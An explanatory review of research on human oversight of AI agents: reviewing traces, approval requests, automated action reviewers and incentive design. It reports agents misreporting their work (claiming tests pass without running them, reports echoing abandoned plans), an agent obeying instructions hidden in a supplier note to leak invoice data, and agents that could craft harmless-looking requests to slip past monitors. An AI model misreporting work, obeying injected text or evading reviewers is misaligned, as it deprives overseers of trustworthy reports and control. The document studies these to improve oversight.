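Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a source link, so the linked evidence could not help them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make evidence easier to look at. They gave 208 people eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two short extracts from sources, which participants could open with buttons on the same page. One group received no explanation, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's level of certainty.

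Participants could open the evidence with one click, and 64% opened both extracts for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Explanations reduced this checking. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every extract, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty.

Overreliance did not detectably rise when people checked less. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people chose to use it 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict and 32.1% with reasons for the certainty, but the differences were not significant. The explanations quoted the extracts, so people could compare the AI's argument with its source, and some said they spotted errors in its logic this way. This result is more favourable to rationales than Google DeepMind's.

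The two studies measured different decisions, though. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so a participant could avoid a wrong prediction without knowing the right answer. That choice resembles a reviewer's decision to escalate a case, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer would then have resolved the case correctly.

The weak correlations described earlier also come from this experiment. People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). The people most inclined to accept a wrong decision may therefore be the least likely to look at the evidence that would expose it, although the correlations don't establish whether trust made people check less or checking lowered their trust.

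The paper reports that the stronger link, between trust in the AI and following its advice, is positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. Average trust hardly differed between the groups, so one of these results is probably a mistake.

People also followed the AI more often when it reported high certainty (62.6% against 46.5%), even though the researchers had chosen claims for which its certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. People likewise responded to hedges that were placed at random.

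A pilot for the study suggests that people may have little need for the AI's argument when they have the sources and enough time. In the pilot, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants concentrated on the extracts and often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and limited participants to five minutes per claim so that they would consider the AI's input.

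Reviewers can look at evidence and still misjudge it. Warren and colleagues had left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. The extracts can also mislead by omission. A refund agent could quote a customer's complaint word for word and leave out the courier's photograph of an undamaged parcel. A reviewer who checks the quote will find it genuine, and will learn about the photograph only by opening the delivery record.

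## Reviewing the record of a web-browsing agent

An agent's full trace should contain whatever a selected quote leaves out, so an operator could give reviewers the trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find errors this way and whether summaries of the trace help. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of AI agents, so other users might do worse.

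Magentic-UI's trace contains:

- the plan, divided into steps
- a description of each action and the agent's reason for it
- a summary of each group of actions
- screenshots from regular intervals, which people can open from the matching action
- the final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it

While the agent works, people can also watch its browser live, take over the controls or send it messages.

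### A ticket price the agent could not find

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might when delegating several jobs to check later. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

saving = 4 × cost of one day's tickets − cost of annual passes

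If the agent underestimates one child's ticket by $5, its answer will be $20 too low, even if every other step is correct.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed the estimate, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so it ignored the prices for residents. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they were watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day. The three participants who noticed this wanted to use different figures: the average, highest or weekend price. Part of the answer therefore depended on choices that were the family's to make, and the agent had made them without saying so.

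The other tasks went better, though the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders and five of ten lists of tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely, so a plausible estimate of a ticket price gave them no reason to check. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people missed errors with this trace, but not how many they would have caught with a better one.

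### Summarising the process or the outcome

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter summaries. For the aquarium task, they might look like this:

| Summary | What it shows | Aquarium example |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | Open the aquarium's website → find day prices → find pass prices → calculate the saving |
| Citation | A written justification, with underlined phrases that open screenshots | "The family would save this amount, based on the <u>day prices</u> and <u>pass prices</u>" |
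| Specification | A checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, and a list of the agent's assumptions | Requirement: the price covers both adults and both children. Assumption: the family will not bring guests |

The flowchart mainly shows the agent's process, the specification mainly shows the outcome, and the citation summary covers both. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information available. They could also open the full trace.

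| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

Participants did best with the specification on both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't seem to have merely made them more suspicious. But they took over two minutes longer with it than with the other summaries, and consulted the original trace more often. Some of its advantage may have come from that extra checking.

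The tasks are a bigger problem for the comparison, because each type of summary was tested on different ones. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. One wrong answer in the flowchart group was a link to files on the dog genome, which most people would struggle to judge, while one in the specification group was a list of gyms near a museum, which is easy to check on a map. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict on some tasks but not on others. The ranking justifies testing specifications further, but it can't show how much they help.

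### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People judged the Frogger rationales similarly, by asking whether they would have given the same reasons.

A sound plan is weak evidence of a correct answer because the agent can carry it out badly. Two agents can both open the right website, collect prices and subtract, even if one finds the youth price and the other guesses it. If the flowchart shows only those main actions, it will look the same in both cases, and a reasonable process will have a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the sense used earlier for hedges.

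A process summary can still reveal a missing step. When the task was to find hikes recommended by people with children, one participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart is therefore better suited to finding steps the agent left out than steps it did badly.

The presence of evidence also reassured some participants. One accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had supporting evidence. Others did not open all the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

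A list of requirements avoids part of this problem because it is based on the user's question. If the agent never looks for the youth price, that requirement stays unticked. A list of assumptions also helps, by turning the agent's unstated choices into questions the user can answer. For example, the family can say whether it lives in Washington without knowing how the agent searched.

Participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant liked that the specification showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other summaries sounded more confident than the agent's work justified. Another pointed out that citations direct a reviewer to the websites the agent chose, when others might give a different answer.

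One participant called the checklist's context "very torn apart" and said they mainly had to check the whole trace themselves. On average, participants preferred the specification, but only narrowly over the citation summary. When eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first on average, although people had missed many errors with it in the opening study.

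### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. Reviewers could click a requirement or assumption to see the matching text and screenshot, and another link opened the original website. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it.

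Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, which now ran on GPT-5. They used the old display for four answers and the new one for four, and two answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Researchers commonly call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

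| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

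The accuracy of the two displays differs by two verdicts, 35 correct out of 48 against 37. The interval for this difference includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the displays are equally good. Many participants also repeated the agent's task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for the two extra correct verdicts. People also found errors faster with the new display, although the interval for the time saved includes zero.

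The rise in confidence could make those missed errors harder to find later. With the old display, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.1 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so an operator could have used low confidence as a cue to recheck an approval. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so this cue disappeared. The comparison includes only 11 missed errors per display, but the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were also often highly confident when they missed defects.

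*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different display. The paper's system selects the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, so a reviewer can change a wrong filter and see the result. Fourteen people used this system for four tasks and ordinary source links for another four, and they could view the agent's steps throughout. If the agent's answer was wrong, they had to submit the correct one themselves.

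Correctly completed tasks took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages, significantly less than the 168 seconds with links. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1% with the live pages, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.9%. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants used the pages to investigate independently, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

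### When a tick repeats the agent's claim

A wrongly ticked requirement can make an error look as if someone has already checked it. In the final Magentic-UI study, the researchers set the ticks according to the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick for any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met.

Suppose the agent estimates the aquarium's youth price but writes that it found the price. The requirement "uses the current youth price" then gets a tick. The tick looks like the result of a separate check, but it only repeats the agent's claim. A reviewer who then checks the arithmetic will find it correct, even though the price is an estimate. Participants often checked calculations in this way while missing errors elsewhere.

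Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to false confidence, but they did not test the display without the ticks. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

Ticks would be more informative if they depended on what the agent's screenshots show. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe an automatic checker that works roughly like this:

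1. A language model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.
2. The checker finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
3. It scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. Where the two conflict, the screenshots take precedence over the agent's claims.
4. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

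Scoring process and outcome separately helps reviewers avoid assuming that a reasonable process led to a correct outcome. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page may deserve full marks for its process, even though the user did not get the product.

Machine-written checklists introduce errors of their own. The model often added requirements that the user had never stated, so the checker penalised agents that had done what the user asked. When the model wrote and scored the criteria in a single step, it tended to fit them to what the agent had done. When criteria overlapped, the checker counted the same mistake several times. A checklist written in advance can't cover every unwanted action, such as buying a warranty along with a product, so the checker looks for these separately.

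With these problems addressed, the checker agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It marked 1% to 8% of failed runs as successes, compared with at least 22% for one earlier checker and at least 45% for another. An operator could also use a checker this accurate to select runs for human review, by sending people the ones it marks as failed. The Magentic-UI studies used hand-made checklists, which did not contain invented requirements, so a display with automatically generated checklists might perform differently.

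### Reporting what the agent did not find or do

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know what was missing from the agent's work as well as what supported its answer. They asked which sources it had not consulted, which options it had passed over, and why it had failed to find something. In the aquarium task, they would have known exactly where to look if they had seen a note such as "Youth price not found, so estimated." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues distinguish information that the agent could not find from information that contradicts the answer, because only a contradiction shows that the answer is wrong.

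Agents' own reports are an unreliable record of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with automatic logs of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and the final message made four claims. But reports were almost as incomplete when the developer left the agent's code alone as when the developer later changed it, so an incomplete report gives a reviewer little warning that the code may need changes.

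In some reports, agents claimed a result without taking the action needed to establish it. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for 36. Simple matching rules could not settle these 99 claims, so the share supported among all claims is probably different.

Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely the further its actions departed from it. A reviewer who relies on the report to judge whether the process was reasonable could therefore be assessing a plan that the agent abandoned. The measure was coarse, because it compared only broad types of action such as reading, writing and running commands. Departing from the plan also did not predict whether a developer later changed the code, so an operator would gain little by selecting sessions for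 review on that basis.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any result the agent claims if its log contains no action that checked it. A program could do this without relying on the agent's account. The reviewer would see "tests pass" next to a warning that no test had run, which is more useful than a longer explanation of why the code should work.

An empty list of evidence can be a similar warning. In a task that Zhang and colleagues examined, someone asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. The agent answered from "domain knowledge" without visiting a page that supported its answer, so the HANSEL display would have shown no evidence. The answer could still be right, but the reviewer would know that nobody had checked it. An operator could use empty lists to select decisions for review without anyone reading a rationale, although the study didn't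 test this.

Selecting evidence can also hide failed searches. HANSEL instructs its language model to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans, which keeps the display short. If the aquarium's website blocked the agent and it took a price from elsewhere, the reviewer might see only the page with the price. A display designed to support an answer therefore needs a separate section listing what the agent looked for and failed to find.

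### Explaining each step in a spreadsheet

Errors might be easier to catch if people reviewed each step before the agent built on it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tried this in Microsoft Excel, where one wrong formula can affect hundreds of cells. Eight people used a prototype agent that paused after each step, described what it had done in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed.

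They liked working in steps but found the explanations insufficient. The agent described what it had done without explaining why it had chosen one option over another. The highlighting showed which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them. The researchers built a new agent, PISTA, in response:

| Problem with the prototype | What PISTA provides |
|---|---|
| People could not tell why the agent had made a choice | A reason for each step, and a way to ask follow-up questions |
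| People saw changed cells but not the calculation | The formula, the cells it uses and the cells it fills |
| People could not predict how an edit would affect later steps | A separate branch for the edited version, with the original preserved |
| Vague instructions left important decisions to the agent | A list of these decisions to edit before the work starts |
| People did not know what to question | Suggested questions and changes at each step |

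The formula display reduces the work of verification. If one formula fills 500 cells, a reviewer can check the formula and the range it covers instead of checking 500 results. The display also shows the calculation itself, which is stronger evidence than a sentence describing it.

Sixteen people then completed one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. On average, they met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% with the simpler version. They detected 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it. These counts include issues that the tool itself flagged, and the number of issues available to find could differ between sessions, so the counts are not detection rates.

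PISTA improved people's understanding. When asked what the agent had done and why, they gave significantly fuller explanations, averaging 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94. They also felt more in control and could correct the agent with shorter instructions. But only six of the 16 used the display of formulas, even though users of the prototype had asked for that information.

Participants reported more trust in PISTA because they could inspect its steps. That trust may be justified if they do inspect the steps, but one participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their results support this for understanding and control, but are much weaker evidence that it leads to better spreadsheets,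 since people met almost the same share of the requirements with or without PISTA.

Having a person take part in every step would also defeat the purpose of selective review. If each refund claim involved six steps and a person spent 20 seconds on each step, 10,000 claims would take about 333 hours. An operator who wants people involved before the agent finishes would have to choose a few steps where it should stop.

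## Approval requests before an agent acts

Many deployed agents already stop at certain steps to ask the user for permission. Unlike review after the task is finished, this lets the user prevent harm, but the work halts until someone answers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Manual mode was the default for all users until August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit one project but can't reach the internet. It asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox.

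### What the request contains

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Others show only "Allow this action?" with no context. For some decisions, products show more information, such as a preview of the changed lines before a file edit.

It is often hard to tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

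A refund agent's request might read "Run issue_refund 48213 40.00?" To judge it, a reviewer would need to know that the claim came after 45 days, that the agent has already refunded the order once, and that the shop can't reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends stating in the request whether the user could undo the action. Its participants also described agents that stayed within their permitted folders but did more than anyone had asked.

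### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan just to add a detail, so the two rates are hard to compare.

A high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is careless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer who rejects only those 5 has an approval rate of 99.5%, and one who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. High approval rates also occur where boredom is not a factor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it judged.

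Measuring reviewers' attention requires including requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those that testers had refused.

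This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate is. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files might do better.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

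Some users are tired of approval requests. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The researchers then offered permissions with a limited scope, such as one folder. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts, so a hurried click gave the agent less access.

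### Automated reviewers that don't see the agent's reasons

Developers have responded mainly by asking users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. Both companies also now offer an automated reviewer in place of the user, and in August 2026 Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers.

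Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without automated review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so it asked the user only three times. A user can override a denial, but the override allows only one retry of that exact action, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

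Anthropic hides the agent's rationale from the automated classifier that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own text, because the agent might argue that an unsafe action is safe. Anthropic also removes the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could plant instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's rationale.

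The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore does not recommend replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

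### When permitted actions produce a forbidden result

Even an accurate description of the next action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

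The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the attachment with the rows it came from and the user's original restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A full log contains these facts, but the reviewer has to find and connect them.

Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, builds the request around the consequence of the action. It contains:

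- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact action, file and recipient, taken from a record that the agent can't edit
- a statement of the combined effect, which begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"
- links to the recorded events that support the statement, with any gaps in the record marked

The request does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. Software traces where each file came from. A file the agent builds from several others keeps the history of all of them, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This could cause false alarms, but sensitive material keeps its history when the agent renames or summarises it.

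Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
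| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Approvals of harmful actions fell by 31 points from the top row to the bottom, while approvals of legitimate actions fell by only 6, so people became better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones, not just more suspicious.

The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence request than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People did equally badly with the two displays when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 harmful actions with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

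Every consequence statement in the user study was correct, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. In a separate test, the monitoring software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked six as lacking enough evidence to decide. When the researchers let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the software can't decide and telling them what evidence is missing. When records were incomplete and the software blocked all such cases, the agent could finish only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

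### A rule for when to ask

Whether an agent should ask at all depends on what the request is likely to prevent. Asking is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > c

An approval request is worth making when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer detects the error, L is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose that 2% of actions are wrong, each error costs $500 and each request costs $2. If reviewers detect half of the errors, a request prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, which is more than the request costs. If they detect a tenth, it prevents an average loss of only $1, which is less than the request costs. Requests break even at a detection rate of 20%.

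Whether asking is worthwhile can therefore depend on the quality of the request. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, a request would prevent a loss of $1.36. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study detected 45% of harmful actions with the short description, which would prevent a loss of $4.50, and about 76% with the consequence request, which would prevent a loss of $7.58. The consequence request took 17 seconds longer to read, which would cost only 28 cents at a dollar a minute. But half of the actions in that study were harmful, and people would probably detect a smaller share if harmful actions were rare.

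The rule leaves out legitimate actions that reviewers wrongly block. If each of these costs $20, the consequence request loses about $1.14 more in blocked work than the short description. It still saves about $1.66 more overall when 2% of actions are wrong. When only 0.5% are wrong, the short description does better, because there are fewer losses to prevent and slightly more legitimate actions to block. This comparison is rough because the study recorded only 17 wrongful refusals with one display and 10 with the other.

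If detection falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, each trivial request makes the reviewer less likely to catch a serious error later. An operator could limit requests to irreversible actions, where L is largest. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible, which would mean about eight requests per thousand actions.

If an automated check stops 89% of errors, the error rate p among the remaining actions falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Asking a person about those actions is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $1,800, assuming the person catches half of the remaining errors.

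### Choosing the step and the question

The rule treats each action separately, but an early mistake can spoil every later step of a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where an agent should pause to take as little of the user's time as possible. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. These people usually checked the result, searched the steps for the first error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The model estimates how long each of these stages takes, then works backwards from the final step to find the best places to pause.

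Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent makes its first error at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent must redo only four. If the first error is at step 8, the agent must redo three steps either way, and the earlier check only shortens the user's search for the error.

In an experiment with 48 people, pausing for a check at points a model selected cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it to a single check at the end. Pausing shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so pausing would save less time with a more reliable agent.

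The model assumes that a user who checks will notice any error, which amounts to setting d at 100%. But participants in the first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The agents' descriptions could also be wrong. One agent reported selecting 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July. An approval request that repeats the agent's description would hide such an error.

*When Should Humans Step In?* addresses a different choice, which is what to ask about within a case. Under its simplest assumptions, the value of asking a person about one factor is:

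value of asking = relevance to the outcome × human judgment that the AI can't predict

If an AI always rates manuscripts one point too high for novelty, an operator can subtract the point without asking anyone. A person's judgment adds more when the AI gives every manuscript almost the same novelty rating, provided that novelty affects the final score. Similarly, the operator of a refund agent might ask a reviewer only whether a photograph shows damage, and let the agent check the dates.

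The researchers tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Predicting reviewers' scores from human judgments on three of ten aspects was almost as accurate as using all ten. However, a language model extracted these judgments from existing reviews, so they were closer to the final scores than fresh judgments would be. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so the AI's assessment of a particular paper did not help choose them.

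| Approach | What it decides | What it tries to save | Assumption about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Whether to ask about an action | Money | Detects a share d of errors |
| Confirmation model | After which steps to pause | The user's time | Notices every error at a check |
| Dispatching model | Which factors to ask about | The number of human judgments | Gives the correct judgment |

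None of these approaches uses the wording of a rationale to decide when to ask for approval. In the dispatching study, the AI wrote a rationale for each factor, but the researchers did not use the text for selection because it was hard to compare across papers.

### Why rare errors make care expensive

Even a well-timed request is useless if the reviewer has no reason to read it carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem grows as AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox", in which careful review almost never changes the result when errors are rare, so an employer must pay more to make it worth the reviewer's effort. A company might then rationally do without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

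Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth 50 cents and detects half of all errors, and the operator pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. If 2% of actions are wrong, checking raises the chance of the bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. If 0.2% are wrong, it must be at least $500. The operator would pay this bonus for almost every action, because most are right even without a check. In the earlier example, the check prevents an average loss of only $5.

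Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if reviewers are paid only for the accuracy of the final results, sustaining even a modest effort requires payments that grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of requests contain a planted error, a $20 bonus repays the 50-cent effort, however rarely the agent makes real mistakes. The average payment is then 50 cents per request.

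The planted actions must not take effect if someone approves them, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them. Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers weigh effort against reward rationally, but the programmers who supervised a coding agent may have become less alert again after it completed just one task correctly.

A better rationale can reduce the accuracy bonus needed to get reviewers to check carefully. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help. At a 2% error rate, a rationale that cuts the cost of a reviewer's effort from 50 cents to 10 cents per check and raises detection from 50% to 80% lowers the required bonus from $50 to $6.25. A rationale could also show which actions are likely to be wrong. If reviewers had to check only a group in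 which 20% of actions were wrong, the required bonus would be $5, even with the original effort cost and detection rate.

But if a rationale only makes checking easier, the necessary bonus still rises as errors become rarer. With the improved rationale, it rises tenfold, from $6.25 to $62.50, when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. And if a rationale is so persuasive that reviewers who check carefully detect only a quarter of errors instead of half, the original $50 bonus has to double.

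## Rationales that state their assumptions: matching patients to clinical trials

Reviewers can check a decision more easily if its rationale separates what the system found from what it took for granted. Reviewers of the web-browsing agent praised its lists of assumptions, but researchers had written those lists by hand. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that produces such a list automatically. VERDICT judges whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial by comparing the patient's medical record with the trial's eligibility rules. It has four outputs:

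- **Decision:** eligible or ineligible.
- **Derivation:** the logical steps from the rules and the record to the decision. The paper calls this the decision trace.
- **Assumptions:** values that the decision depends on but that neither the record nor the hospital's policy on missing information supplies.
- **Pivotal conditions:** a smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision.

A language model translates the rules and the record into logic. The decision then comes from a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. VERDICT's rationales are therefore based on the calculation that produced the decision, unlike the Frogger rationales, which imitated what a player might have said.

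### One patient, step by step

Suppose a trial accepts adults with type 2 diabetes who take neither insulin nor steroids and whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is at least 45. The patient is a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes insulin. Her record lists no steroids and contains no kidney test. The hospital's policy is to assume that patients don't take medicines that aren't listed in their records, and to treat missing test results as unknown.

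First, the language model splits the rule into conditions and looks for each one in the record.

| Condition | Value for this patient | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | Observed in the record |
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Observed in the record |
| Takes insulin | Yes | Observed in the record |
| Takes steroids | No | Imputed, meaning that the policy supplied it |
| eGFR | Unknown | Unresolved |

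The remaining steps are:

1. The solver checks whether the rule and the four known values can all be true, whatever the eGFR. They can't, because the rule forbids insulin, so the decision is "ineligible". This contradiction is the derivation.
2. A second solver finds the fewest known values that would have to change for the rule to hold. Only "takes insulin" has to change, so that is the pivotal condition.
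3. The rule also needs an eGFR, so the second solver picks a number that satisfies it, such as 45. The exact number is arbitrary, so VERDICT reports the requirement as its assumption: an eGFR of at least 45.
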